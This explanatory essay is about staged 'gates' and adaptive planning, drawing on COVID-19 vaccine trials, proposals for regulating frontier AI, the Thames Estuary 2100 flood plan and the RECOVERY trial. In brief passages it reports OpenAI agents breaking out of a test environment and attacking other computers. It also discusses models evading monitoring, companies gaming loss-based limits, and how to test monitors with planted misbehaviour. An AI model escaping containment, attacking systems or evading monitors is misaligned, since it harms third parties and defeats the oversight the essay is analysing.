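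If a company's tests of a new model are inconclusive, a threshold allows the company to release it because no test has shown a danger, but a gate forbids this because no test has shown that the model is safe enough. A gate therefore shifts the burden of proof from the people who want to stop to those who want to proceed.

The developer usually knows the most about its project and runs most of the tests, so the choice between a threshold and a gate affects how it tests. A developer that wants to grow does better under a threshold if it doesn't look too hard for the signal that would trigger it. Under a gate, it has a reason to test early and thoroughly, but also to choose tests it expects to pass.

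### What gates save and what they cost

Suppose a project has three stages that cost 10, 100 and 1,000, and half of all projects pass each of the first two. If the funder pays for each stage only after the project has passed the one before, the expected cost is

10 + 0.5 × 100 + 0.25 × 1,000 = 310

Running all three stages at once costs 1,110. Funding each stage only after the previous milestone is met saves 800 on average, and 750 of that comes from not paying for the third stage of projects that fail earlier.

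Running the stages together is faster, though. Say that 80% of the projects that reach the third stage succeed, so that 0.25 × 0.8 = 20% succeed overall. An earlier finish is worth something only if the project works, so running everything together pays when

0.2 × value of earlier success > 800

which means a value of more than 4,000. Few commercial projects gain that much from speed, but a pandemic vaccine easily can.

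There are also choices in between. The table assumes that each stage takes a year.

| Plan | Expected cost | Years to finish |
|---|---|---|
| One stage at a time | 310 | 3 |
| First two together, then the third | 360 | 2 |
| First alone, then the other two together | 560 | 2 |
| All three together | 1,110 | 1 |

Overlapping the two cheap stages costs 50 and saves a year, which is worthwhile if succeeding a year earlier is worth more than 250. Saving a second year costs another 750 and is worthwhile only if that year is worth more than 3,750. A funder who values a year at between 250 and 3,750 should therefore overlap the early stages but wait until their milestones are met before funding the expensive one.

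The order of the tests also affects the expected cost. If tests can run in any order, the cheapest plan starts with the test that has the lowest ratio of cost to probability of stopping the project. Suppose one test costs 10 and stops 10% of projects, while another costs 30 and stops 50%. Starting with the more expensive test costs 30 + 0.5 × 10 = 35 on average, compared with 10 + 0.9 × 30 = 37 for starting with the cheaper one.

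Gates also reject some good projects. If each of three successive gates rejects 10% of the good projects that reach it, about 27% of good projects fail to pass all three. A funder with many candidates can tolerate this loss more easily than a funder with only one.

The arithmetic for running stages together counts only money, so it does not apply to a stage that could hurt people, such as giving a vaccine to millions or releasing a model. In 2020, vaccine developers and governments spent money before the evidence was in, but they waited for that evidence before offering the vaccines to the public.

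### Gates in the COVID-19 vaccine trials

Developers test a vaccine in three phases. In phase 1 they give it to a few dozen healthy volunteers to choose a dose and look for obvious side effects. In phase 2 they measure the immune response in hundreds of people. In phase 3 they give tens of thousands of volunteers either the vaccine or a placebo and count how many in each group fall ill.

Companies overlapped the three phases of COVID-19 vaccine trials in 2020. Pfizer and BioNTech ran all three under a single trial plan, while the American government paid other companies to build up manufacturing at the same time. But people outside the trials had to wait for a vaccine until the FDA had reviewed the phase 3 results.

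The American company Merck ended work on both of its COVID-19 vaccines in January 2021, after the first milestone, phase 1, because they produced weaker immune responses than infection did or than other companies had reported for their vaccines. Two months later it agreed to help manufacture Johnson & Johnson's vaccine instead. The German company CureVac learned that its vaccine was weak much later and at far greater cost. In June 2021, its trial of about 40,000 people showed that the vaccine was only 48% effective, and that October the company withdrew its application to European regulators.

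When the vaccine and placebo groups are the same size, the calculation behind such a figure is

efficacy = 1 − (cases in the vaccine group / cases in the placebo group)

Pfizer planned a final analysis once 164 volunteers had fallen ill, with interim analyses at 32, 62, 92 and 120 cases. Researchers have to fix these points in advance because each extra analysis gives a useless treatment another chance to pass by luck. If they analyze the data at five evenly spaced points and apply the usual 5% standard each time, a useless treatment will pass at least once in about 14% of trials. Statisticians therefore demand stronger evidence at each analysis. A board of outside experts, not the company's managers, examined Pfizer's results as they came in.

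Pfizer dropped the 32-case analysis after discussions with the FDA. On 9 November 2020, with 94 cases, the company announced that the vaccine was more than 90% effective. The final analysis included 170 cases, 162 in the placebo group and 8 in the vaccine group, which gives an efficacy of 1 − 8/162 = 95%.

Emergency authorisation required follow-up data as well as a good efficacy result. In October 2020 the FDA published a rule, which the White House at first resisted, that companies applying for authorisation should have followed at least half of their volunteers for two months after the last dose. Vaccine side effects usually appear within six weeks, and the FDA also wanted evidence that protection did not disappear immediately. The rule made authorisation before the presidential election on 3 November practically impossible. Pfizer applied on 20 November, eleven days after announcing its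 first result, so by then the rule was causing very little delay.

Even a large trial can miss a rare harm. If 20,000 people receive a vaccine and none of them develops a given side effect, the trial shows with 95% confidence only that the true rate is below about 3 in 20,000, or 1 in 6,700. The clotting disorder that led to the pause in use of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine occurred about once in 530,000 doses. No trial of practical size could have measured that rate, so a product still needs monitored indicators and thresholds after it passes its last milestone.

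### A two-stage rule for releasing AI

In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2025) work out where a regulator should put gates for AI. In their model, people benefit from using an AI system, but its use may also harm everyone else, for example by making fraud easier. The developer bears only the share of that harm that falls on it as one member of society, and is at least as optimistic as everyone else about how large the harm will be. Without regulation, it will release some systems that do more harm than good.

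Under their two-stage remedy, the regulator first decides whether the expected harm is low enough for immediate release. If it isn't, the developer must test the system on a limited number of users, which the regulator sets. After seeing the results, the regulator either allows full release or makes the developer withdraw the system.

An example with invented numbers shows how to choose the size of the test. Suppose each test user causes an expected loss to society of 100. Learning whether the system is good is worth 1 million on average, because society can then release it to everyone if it is good and withhold it if it is bad. A test on 10,000 people is certain to reveal which it is, and a smaller test on n people reveals it with probability √(n / 10,000), which is one of the forms the model allows.

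| Test users | Chance of learning the truth | Expected value of the test | Expected loss | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32% | 316,000 | 100,000 | 216,000 |
| 2,500 | 50% | 500,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 5,000 | 71% | 707,000 | 500,000 | 207,000 |
| 10,000 | 100% | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

The best test has 2,500 users, although it has only a 50% chance of revealing anything. A developer that counted half of the loss would choose 10,000 users, and society would gain nothing from the test.

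Economists usually prefer to tax a harm, as Acemoglu and Lensman do for the adoption of AI. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a tax equal to the actual damage works if the developer and the regulator have the same expectations. But suppose a system earns its developer 40 per user, and the developer expects it to do 10 of damage to others per user while the regulator expects 60. The developer goes ahead because it expects to pay only 10 in tax, and by the regulator's estimate society loses 20 per user.

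The regulator could instead charge the 60 in advance, which would prevent that release. But an optimistic developer would still run too large a test, because it also expects better news from testing. To correct this, the tax would have to depend on how optimistic the developer is. The regulator cannot observe that, and a developer who was asked would claim to be less optimistic to reduce the tax. A single rate would suit only the average developer. A limit on the number of test users avoids the problem, because the regulator can set it without knowing what the developer believes. A tax that took all the revenue of a developer who exceeded the limit would also work, but it would effectively be a limit.

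Financial regulators already use a similar approach. In 2015, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set up a "regulatory sandbox" in which firms try new products on small groups of customers. More than 50 financial regulators have since done the same.

The model gives good reason not to rely on taxes or lawsuits alone, but it fits some AI risks better than others. In the model, a withdrawn system does no further harm and damage grows in proportion to the number of users, so at least a small test is worthwhile. Neither assumption holds for a system that could break out of its test environment and attack other computers, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. A developer would need to show that it could contain such a system before giving any test user access.

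### What a company publishes before a release

A regulator who has to approve a release depends on evidence from the developer, who may be able to choose when to provide it. *Real Option AI* (Buhai, 2025) models a company that decides when to upgrade its product and how often to publish noisy measures of its performance and safety. The company can issue a cheap patch that is easy to reverse or a costly major upgrade that is hard to reverse.

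If controlling the flow of information is cheap enough, the company does best to stop publishing results when it is close to a release decision. It then ships either a patch or a major upgrade. Buhai calls this two-step pattern a release ladder. The theory predicts that published results will dip just before a big release, and that heavy debt can distort the timing of major upgrades but not of patches.

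If companies behave like this, a regulator who relies on voluntary publication will have the least information just when a decision is due. The regulator could set the dates and contents of reports in advance and treat a missing report as a failed test.

### OpenAI's reviews

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes developing and releasing models in stages, similar to the phases of a vaccine trial. Researchers keep a model in closed environments while they develop it. After tests of whether it behaves as intended, staff may use it under close monitoring. The public gets access last, with added protection against misuse. The company requires a review before a model moves to the next stage.

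The reviewers work for OpenAI, however. OpenAI's *updating our preparedness framework* explains that an internal advisory group reads separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advises the company's leaders on whether to deploy it. Vaccine companies also study their own products, but they don't decide whether to approve them for public use.

Outside evaluators could make these reviews more credible if they had enough access. Altman had said that OpenAI would give them employee-level access, but the pilot programme it announced in November appears much more restrictive, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

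The standard of evidence is also unsettled. OpenAI says it is working towards a full safety case, a structured argument of the kind used in the aviation and nuclear industries. It concedes that such arguments are hard to make rigorous for AI because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability. For now, a gate that required aviation-style proof would stop everything, and any weaker requirement depends on someone's judgement of how much evidence is enough.

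### A wait before one model helps build the next

On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined a law that would put gates inside AI companies as well as at release. It would apply to companies at or near the frontier, and has five parts:

- Companies would assess the risks each time they began to train a new frontier model or use one internally.
- Government agencies or licensed outside testers would examine models, with the power to block releases and internal training.
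- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with access like an employee's.
- Companies would wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Companies could not train or deploy models above set levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

The last of these is a gate. The wait alone is not a gate, because it ends on a fixed day regardless of what anyone finds. It would become part of one if testers examined the model during that time and could extend the wait. In the September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) had wanted outside evaluators to confirm that companies had taken enough time to make their models safe.

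A fixed wait slows fast development proportionally more than slow development. Suppose a company takes b days to build a new model with the help of the last one, and must first wait w days. Each generation then takes (b + w) / b times as long. With a 75-day wait, a company that needs 180 days per model takes 1.4 times as long, while one that needs only 30 takes 3.5 times as long. The wait would slow development most if AI did nearly all the work of building its successors, which is the situation Amodei wants to prevent. These factors are upper limits, since researchers can keep working with the older model during the wait.

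Anthropic has begun with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it may use the model for safety and security work. In the example, the wait would lengthen a 180-day cycle by 8% and a 30-day cycle by 47%.

Anthropic has also postponed the first stage of training its next generation of models from November to January. It will wait longer if its progress on security and alignment falls short, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). This is closer to scaling up only after a milestone is met, although Anthropic alone will judge whether it has made enough progress.

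The outside testers' power would depend on what they must show. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* describes a confidential Anthropic proposal, obtained by *Politico*, under which the government could block only models that threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California's SB 53 uses similar figures to define a catastrophic risk. If officials had to establish such a threat before they could act, the burden of proof would return to them and the rule would work as a threshold.

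### Limits based on perplexity

On the same day as Amodei's outline, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI may become relative to people, and pass each limit only after showing that they have adequate safeguards. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had already suggested perplexity as a shared measure of progress (*Perplexity and Intelligence*, 2026).

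A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that might come next. If it gave probabilities p₁, p₂, … pₙ to the n tokens that actually followed, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

Suppose a model gave the first token a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8. The product is 1/16 and the perplexity is √16 = 4, so the model was as unsure, on average, as someone choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave both tokens a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Developers usually report the natural logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, which is 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

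OpenAI measures its models' loss on some of its own code that it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). OpenAI expects further transformative abilities at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026) that pretraining loss fell by 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take 2.7 years at the old rate and less than five months at the new one, so companies that want a gate at 0.70 may not have long to agree on it.

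Developers can measure loss early, before reinforcement learning begins. Loss also reflects improvements in algorithms, so a limit on it would not go out of date as a limit on computing power does. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026) reports that Pachocki prefers loss to standard benchmarks, which he considers open to interpretation and easier to game.

In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic co-founder Kaplan (2026) replied for the company. He published Anthropic's own loss figures and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, and developers can alter it by changing how they train models or format the test. A limit on loss would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thought might be more dangerous.

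Some figures from his reply, reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), support the first point. They compare the loss of four OpenAI models with their scores on an index of general capability that Anthropic uses.

| Model | Loss before reinforcement learning | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

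A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, similarly points out that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2.

Companies would also game a limit differently from a benchmark, because a company trying to stay under a limit wants its model to look worse than it is. It could leave material that resembles the test out of the first stage of training, then teach the same skills through reinforcement learning. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because each company measures loss on its own private code. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) notes that, for the same reason, scores cannot be compared between companies, although trends can.

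OpenAI and Anthropic disagree less than this exchange suggests. OpenAI wants to use perplexity alongside other tests, and Anthropic wants to combine several measures, including a model's ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Loss seems useful as an early signal that closer examination is needed, but Kaplan's figures are a good reason not to rely on it alone.

OpenAI wants the first limit on scaling up to depend on how well people can monitor a model, but *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (ai-today.org, 2026) notes that the company has not yet specified the cutoff or what evidence would be enough to pass it. Downes (2026), in a comment on *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

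That is too harsh for a first proposal, since companies could define such a test. They might plant examples of misbehaviour in a model's ordinary work and count how many the monitors catch. If the monitors caught all 300 of 300 planted examples, companies could be 95% confident that they miss fewer than 1%, by the same statistics that apply to rare side effects. The result would hold only for misbehaviour similar to the planted examples.

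### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), an article in Transformer, compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026, none of which is yet law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones and leave stronger state laws in place.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act has the clearest gate, because developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would let officials block a model, but it sets no binding federal safety standards for developers to meet beforehand.

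The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would place government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. Liability works like the tax on actual damage in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, so it would do least to restrain the developers who are most confident that nothing will go wrong, and the evaluators would have to make up for that.

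Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start. At the rate Cotra and colleagues measured, OpenAI's model loss would fall by another 0.23 in that time, as much as it fell between GPT-3.5 and the model that began to produce new mathematics. The rate may not last, but Congress could shorten the delay for the simplest measures, such as placing evaluators.

An approval rule that covers only release would also miss much of the danger. OpenAI's agents attacked another company while they were still being tested, and a thief could steal a model its developer never meant to publish. Approval has to come before the step that can do the harm, which for the most capable models may be training or internal use.

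### How gates fail

Developers who mark their own tests have an interest in the result, and even honest ones can mislead themselves. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck, and the company adjusts the model and tries again after each failure. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one pass in ten is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The real chance may be higher, because the developer learns about the test with each adjustment. The company may end up with a model that is better at the test but no safer. Vaccine trials avoid this problem by fixing in advance how many times researchers will analyze the data. An AI evaluator could similarly limit retakes, report every attempt and keep some tests secret.

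Rivals can also scale up without meeting the milestones. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead that waits 90 days while its rivals continue loses its entire lead.

 

Pachocki makes the same point about any company that slows down alone. Shared rules would help because each company would know what the others had to do, but only if somebody could check that they did it. A national law would bind all companies in the country but not those abroad.

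Funders often feel that money already spent on a project is a reason to continue, which can lead them to fund the last stage of a weak project. Suppose the three-stage project has passed two stages at a cost of 110 and now needs 1,000 for the third. If success is worth 1,500 and has an 80% chance, the expected return is 1,200 and the funder should continue. If new evidence cuts the chance to 50%, the expected return is only 750 and the funder should stop. The 110 should not affect the decision because it is spent either way.

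At-risk investment changes this calculation. If the funder had already paid 900 of the 1,000, finishing would cost only 100, and a 50% chance of success would easily justify it. That reasoning is sound for money but not for safety, because manufacturing doses early does not make a vaccine safer. An AI company has likewise paid most of a model's cost by the time it considers release, so its financial incentive to approve the model is strongest then. It should therefore set the safety standard for release before training begins and leave the decision to someone who does not profit from the release.

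## Changing course when the evidence changes

A project that fails at a milestone gate stops, but the problem it was meant to solve remains. People who have prepared an alternative can switch to it without having to search for one first. Flood planners have a well-developed method for preparing alternatives, because they build defences that last for decades without knowing how far the sea will rise.

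### How adaptive pathways work

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) introduced the method by merging two earlier approaches to planning. In a standard teaching example, planners take five steps to deal with an invented river, the Waas, which becomes too shallow for cargo ships in dry spells.

1. State the goal in a way that anyone can check. On the Waas, ships should be unable to sail for less than 2% of the year, or about seven days. The recent average is 29 days.
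2. Find the conditions under which each measure stops meeting the goal, and estimate when they will arrive. Haasnoot and colleagues call this a measure's "sell-by date". In 30 simulated futures, switching to medium-sized ships helps only briefly. Small-scale dredging can last until late in the century, and large-scale dredging or small ships last the full 100 years.
3. Map which measures can follow which. The result looks like a metro map, with stations where planners can change from one measure to another.
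4. Choose first steps that work for now and leave good options for later. Small-scale dredging does both. Large-scale dredging would also meet the goal, but the planners would be paying for it before they needed it.
5. Monitor signposts and prepare the next measure. On the Waas, planners record dry spells, find places to put the dredged soil and, later, require shipping companies to replace old vessels with smaller ones.

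The best signpost is often something that shows change sooner than the goal itself. Suppose a city wants protection against any flood less extreme than a once-in-1,000-years event. Its chance of seeing a flood that extreme in 50 years is about 5%. If rising seas made these floods twice as frequent, the chance would still be only about 10%, so the city would probably see none either way and couldn't tell whether the risk had changed. Average sea level, which gauges record every day, would show the change much sooner.

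### Working out the decision date

Planners have to choose the next measure well before the present one fails:

decision date = expected failure date − lead time

Suppose a sea wall built in 2020 can cope with 50 cm of sea-level rise, and its replacement would take 30 years to plan, approve and build.

| Sea-level rise per year | Wall fails in | Decision date | Rise by the decision date |
|---|---|---|---|
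| 5 mm | 2120 | 2090 | 35 cm |
| 10 mm | 2070 | 2040 | 20 cm |
| 15 mm | 2053 | 2023 | 5 cm |

At the fastest rate, the decision was due in 2023, when the sea had risen by only a tenth of what the wall can take. Planners who discover this in 2026 need not start building at once. If they can cut ten years from the lead time by finishing the design and getting permission in advance, they have until 2033 to decide. But if they review the plan only in 2030 and 2040, they have to decide in 2030.

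### The Thames Estuary 2100 plan

London was one of the first places to plan a major project this way. The Environment Agency, which manages flood risk in England, began work on the flood defence plan in 2002 and published the final version in 2012. The plan covers the Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates that close against surges from the North Sea, and more than 330 km of walls and embankments. These defences protect 1.42 million people, according to the agency's *Taking an adaptive approach*.

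The planners' central estimate was a 90 cm rise in extreme water levels by 2100. Their first guess at a worst case was 4.2 m, which they later cut to 2.7 m. They prepared four packages of measures to cover this range. The existing system, if improved, could cope with a rise of about 2.3 m, but a rise of 4.2 m would require a new barrage across the river. All four packages began with similar work, such as raising existing walls, and diverged only after the sea had risen by more than 50 cm, so London could start without choosing among them.

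The Thames Estuary 2100 plan has ten signposts. The most important are sea level and the height of surge tides, and the others include the condition of the defences and the number of people and homes at risk. The Environment Agency reviews the signposts every five years and updates the plan every ten. The agency's *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023* lists what changed in the first full update.

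| Step | Deadline in 2012 | Deadline in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Raise defences downstream of the barrier | 2040 | 2040 |
| Raise defences upstream of the barrier | 2065 | 2050 |
| Choose how to replace or upgrade the barrier | 2050 | 2040 |
| Have the chosen option working | 2070 | 2070 |

The barrier decision moved because the agency now allows 30 years for planning, approval and construction instead of 20. It also raised its estimate of the planning time for downstream defences from 5 years to between 10 and 15. To meet the 2040 deadline, planning has to begin by 2030 at the latest, even before allowing for construction. The agency also reopened the choice of barrier. It had favoured upgrading the present one or building another at Long Reach, but in new estimates the costs and benefits of all the options are much closer.

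The Environment Agency attributed the earlier upstream deadline to accelerating sea-level rise and better climate models. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) explains more specifically that the sea was rising about as fast as the original plan had expected, which is why the 2070 date stayed the same, but the barrier was closing more often. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that frequent closures leave less time for maintenance and make the barrier less reliable. Higher walls upstream would let the agency leave the gates open on more high tides.

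Some of the extra closures had little to do with the sea, because over several decades the Environment Agency had begun using the barrier to reduce river flooding further upstream, which was not its original purpose. Planners who watched only the sea level would have missed this problem. The agency has set a limit of 50 closures a year on average and will change how it operates the barrier in 2035.

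The 2070 date is now in doubt too. In August 2026, officials told the *Financial Times* that the barrier would need replacing between 2050 and 2060, at a cost of at least £20 billion, according to the IET's *Thames Barrier may need £20bn replacement decades earlier than predicted*. Greenwich Wire (2026) attributes this to heavier use than expected. With a lead time of 30 years, the decision would have been due between 2020 and 2030. Waiting until 2040 would leave only 10 to 20 years, so the government should either decide much sooner or find a way to reduce closures and speed up approval.

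### Whether pathway plans improve outcomes

Allison, Haasnoot and colleagues (2021), in *Literature review on an adaptive approach to flood and coastal risk management*, call adaptive pathways the most effective tool available for managing risk over long periods. However, the Environment Agency published that review, and one of its authors had helped invent the method. Werners, Wise and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptation pathways*, describe the method's usefulness in practice as unproven. They found 19 distinct cases, all in land and water management, and little evidence about which version of the method suits which decision.

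Better evidence will be hard to get. Haasnoot and colleagues quote an earlier warning that nobody can prove a planning method by watching one plan without a competing plan running in parallel. London has only one estuary, so two plans can't run there side by side. The agency has carried out its reviews and acted on them, which doesn't happen with many plans, but nobody knows whether a conventional plan with a generous safety margin would have cost less or protected people better.

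Allison and colleagues recommend the method for coasts, where the sea rises steadily, but find it harder to apply to inland surface flooding, which is more random. They add that monitoring often suffers from confusion about who is responsible or from a lack of money.

### The RECOVERY trial

Unlike flood planners, medical researchers can compare options side by side. In March 2020, when doctors had no proven treatment for COVID-19, Peter Horby and Martin Landray of the University of Oxford launched the RECOVERY trial in British hospitals. A computer randomly assigned each patient to usual care, either alone or with one of several drugs. Once the researchers had a clear answer about a drug, they stopped assigning new patients to it, and they could add another drug without setting up a new trial.

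Sharing one comparison group also saved time. Suppose researchers want to test four drugs, each on 2,000 patients, against 4,000 patients who receive usual care. Four separate trials, each with its own comparison group, would need 24,000 patients, while a shared trial would need 12,000.

| Treatment | Deaths within 28 days | Deaths with usual care | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydroxychloroquine | 27.0% | 25.0% | Dropped, June 2020 |
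| Dexamethasone | 22.9% | 25.7% | Adopted, June 2020 |
| Lopinavir–ritonavir | 23% | 22% | Dropped, June 2020 |
| Tocilizumab, added in April 2020 | 31% | 35% | Adopted, February 2021 |

Dexamethasone is a cheap steroid that hospitals already stocked. Among patients on ventilators, it cut deaths from 41.4% to 29.3%, or one life saved for every eight treated. Among those receiving oxygen without a ventilator, deaths fell from 26.2% to 23.3%. Patients who needed no oxygen did slightly worse with the drug, possibly by chance, so doctors did not give it to everyone.

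Other organisations changed course on hydroxychloroquine with much weaker evidence. The FDA authorised emergency use in March 2020, when the most publicised evidence was a French study of 36 patients, and withdrew the authorisation in June. On 22 May a paper in *The Lancet* reported that the drug increased deaths, and WHO paused the hydroxychloroquine part of its own trial. British regulators asked RECOVERY's independent data monitoring committee to check its results, and the committee found no reason to stop. *The Lancet* paper was retracted on 4 June because its data could not be verified. RECOVERY dropped the drug the next day, after a comparison of about 4,700 of its patients found no benefit.

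The researchers could not fix the size of the trial at the start because nobody knew how many people would fall ill. The steering committee chose the enrolment target for dexamethasone during the trial, without having seen the results. Only the monitoring committee had seen them, and its job was to speak up if the evidence became strong enough to change treatment. People can set fair criteria late, provided they do not yet know what result the criteria will lead to.

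### Laws with branches and review dates

Legislators can also prepare alternatives before they need them. In the Financial Times' *How to legislate for AI in an age of uncertainty*, a law professor at Penn State proposes that they pass several sets of AI rules now, each to take effect automatically under stated conditions. Heavy job losses might trigger higher unemployment benefits and taxes on the rich, while job growth might trigger better sick leave and fewer corporate subsidies. Evidence that AI harms children could trigger limits on their access to it.

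The main advantage of a conditional law is a shorter lead time. Suppose a legislature takes 18 months to pass a law and an agency takes 6 months to put it into effect. If people need the protection by January 2029, legislators have to start by January 2027. If they have already passed a conditional law, the condition can be met as late as July 2028 and the protection will still be in place on time.

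Several American states already have such laws. They will end or reconsider their expansion of Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, if the federal government pays less than 90% of the cost. That condition is easy to check, but it is harder to tell whether AI has caused job losses, because unemployment may also rise in an ordinary recession. The cause matters if the law taxes AI companies, though hardly at all if it only raises benefits. The professor would let courts settle disputes about whether a condition has been met, which could use up much of the time saved.

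Conditional laws can also go out of date. South Dakota passed an abortion ban in 2005 that took effect 17 years later, when the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade*. An AI law that took effect after such a long delay might regulate products that no longer existed, so legislators need to review the provisions that have not yet taken effect as well as those that have.

*Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends planned reviews and updates as the default for new technologies. It borrows the idea that regulation is itself a technology, with benefits and risks, from Jonathan Wiener, a law professor at Duke University. In earlier work with the economist Lori Bennear, Wiener distinguished rules that adjust automatically from rules that officials review and then decide whether to change. Automatic adjustment is faster and harder to block, but review lets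 officials respond to things that nobody foresaw.

Under California's SB 53, a state department must assess every year from 2027 whether the law's definitions still fit the technology, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature. Scheduled reviews can also run late. The US Clean Air Act requires a review of air quality standards every five years, and the government has often missed the deadline. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) suggests that public bodies review their AI controls every three or six months, though nobody has tested the proposal.

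An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators than a review date. Most of the emergency powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act of 2020 were set to expire after two years, with a vote in Parliament every six months. But members had to keep or reject the temporary powers as a whole, so a member who objected to one power had little choice but to let it continue. Voting on each power separately would have made the reviews more useful.

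Companies may also change their behaviour in response to a rule, which *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* treats as a separate risk. If a tax begins when a company replaces 1,000 workers with AI, some companies will stop at 999 or move the work to contractors. A tax that rose gradually would give them less reason to do so.

### A pivot in interpretability research

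Research programmes also have to choose whether to persist or change course. Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside neural networks, had long hoped to explain a model's mechanisms completely. On 3 December 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team would focus on safety work that could prove useful within 18 months.

As evidence for the change, Lindsey said that a complete account of a model had proved difficult, while translating its internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already bases some of its monitors for models in use on such translation tools, although the team does not think the tools are reliable enough to be the main line of defence.

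Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind described a similar change about a year earlier in the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*. Nanda's team now judges its work by testable tasks that stand in for important safety problems, so researchers can tell when a method is failing. Someone who aims to explain a whole network has no comparable test, because nobody knows how much of the explanation is still missing.

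The 18-month limit makes sense if dangerous models may arrive soon, since a method that takes five years to develop would be too late for models that arrive in two. If progress is slower than expected, researchers may regret neglecting work that takes longer. Two leading teams have now moved in the same direction, which makes the world's research portfolio less diverse. Funders outside the companies could offset this by supporting some of the slower work.

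### Telling a pivot from moving the goalposts

People who have missed a target can always describe a retreat as a pivot. Three questions help to tell the difference:

- Did they write down the criteria for changing course before they knew the result?
- Is the goal the same as before?
- Does someone outside the organisation check the evidence?

RECOVERY's decision to drop hydroxychloroquine does well on all three. The goal was still to reduce deaths, an independent committee examined the data, and the people who set the target numbers had not seen the results. The Thames update does well on the first two, because the agency had published its signposts and review dates and still aimed to protect the same estuary. The outside check is weaker, since the agency reviews its own plan.

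Anthropic's interpretability shift is harder to judge. Amodei's 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* set the goal that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027. The team is still working towards that, so its goal has changed only if it was originally to understand networks fully. Amodei also gave no rule for when to abandon one approach and try another. The team could make its next change easier to judge by publishing now what its monitors should be able to catch by June 2028, when the 18 months end, and letting outsiders test them.

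The second question is useful only if the goal is specific. A company whose stated goal is "safe AI" can make almost any change and say its goal is the same. For example, when Anthropic removed the implied pause from its Responsible Scaling Policy, it gave up a specific promise while keeping its general aim.

A change can fail one of the tests and still be right. New evidence may concern something nobody thought to set criteria for, as when the clotting disorder appeared in 2021. The outside check then matters more, because there are no earlier criteria to compare the decision with.

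### What a pivot costs

Early choices can make later ones more expensive, which planners call lock-in. Suppose a town can build a barrier now for 100, or build a small wall for 40 and face a 50% chance of needing the barrier later. The wall seems cheaper, at an average of 40 + 0.5 × 100 = 90. But if people build houses behind the wall, where the barrier would go, moving them might add 30 to the barrier's cost. The average then rises to 40 + 0.5 × 130 = 105, and the town should build the barrier now unless postponing the expense is worth more than 5. The town could also build the wall and keep the site empty, which would probably be cheaper than either. An AI developer can create a similar lock-in by building all its safety tools around one model design.

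Changing course also reduces trust, because other people make plans that depend on the old course. Under the Environment Agency's *What needs to be done across the estuary*, the owners of flood defences are responsible for raising them. Owners upstream of the Thames Barrier who had expected to finish by 2065 lost 15 years when the deadline moved to 2050. If the review date is published, owners at least know when a change may come. AI companies need similar notice to rely on one another's commitments.

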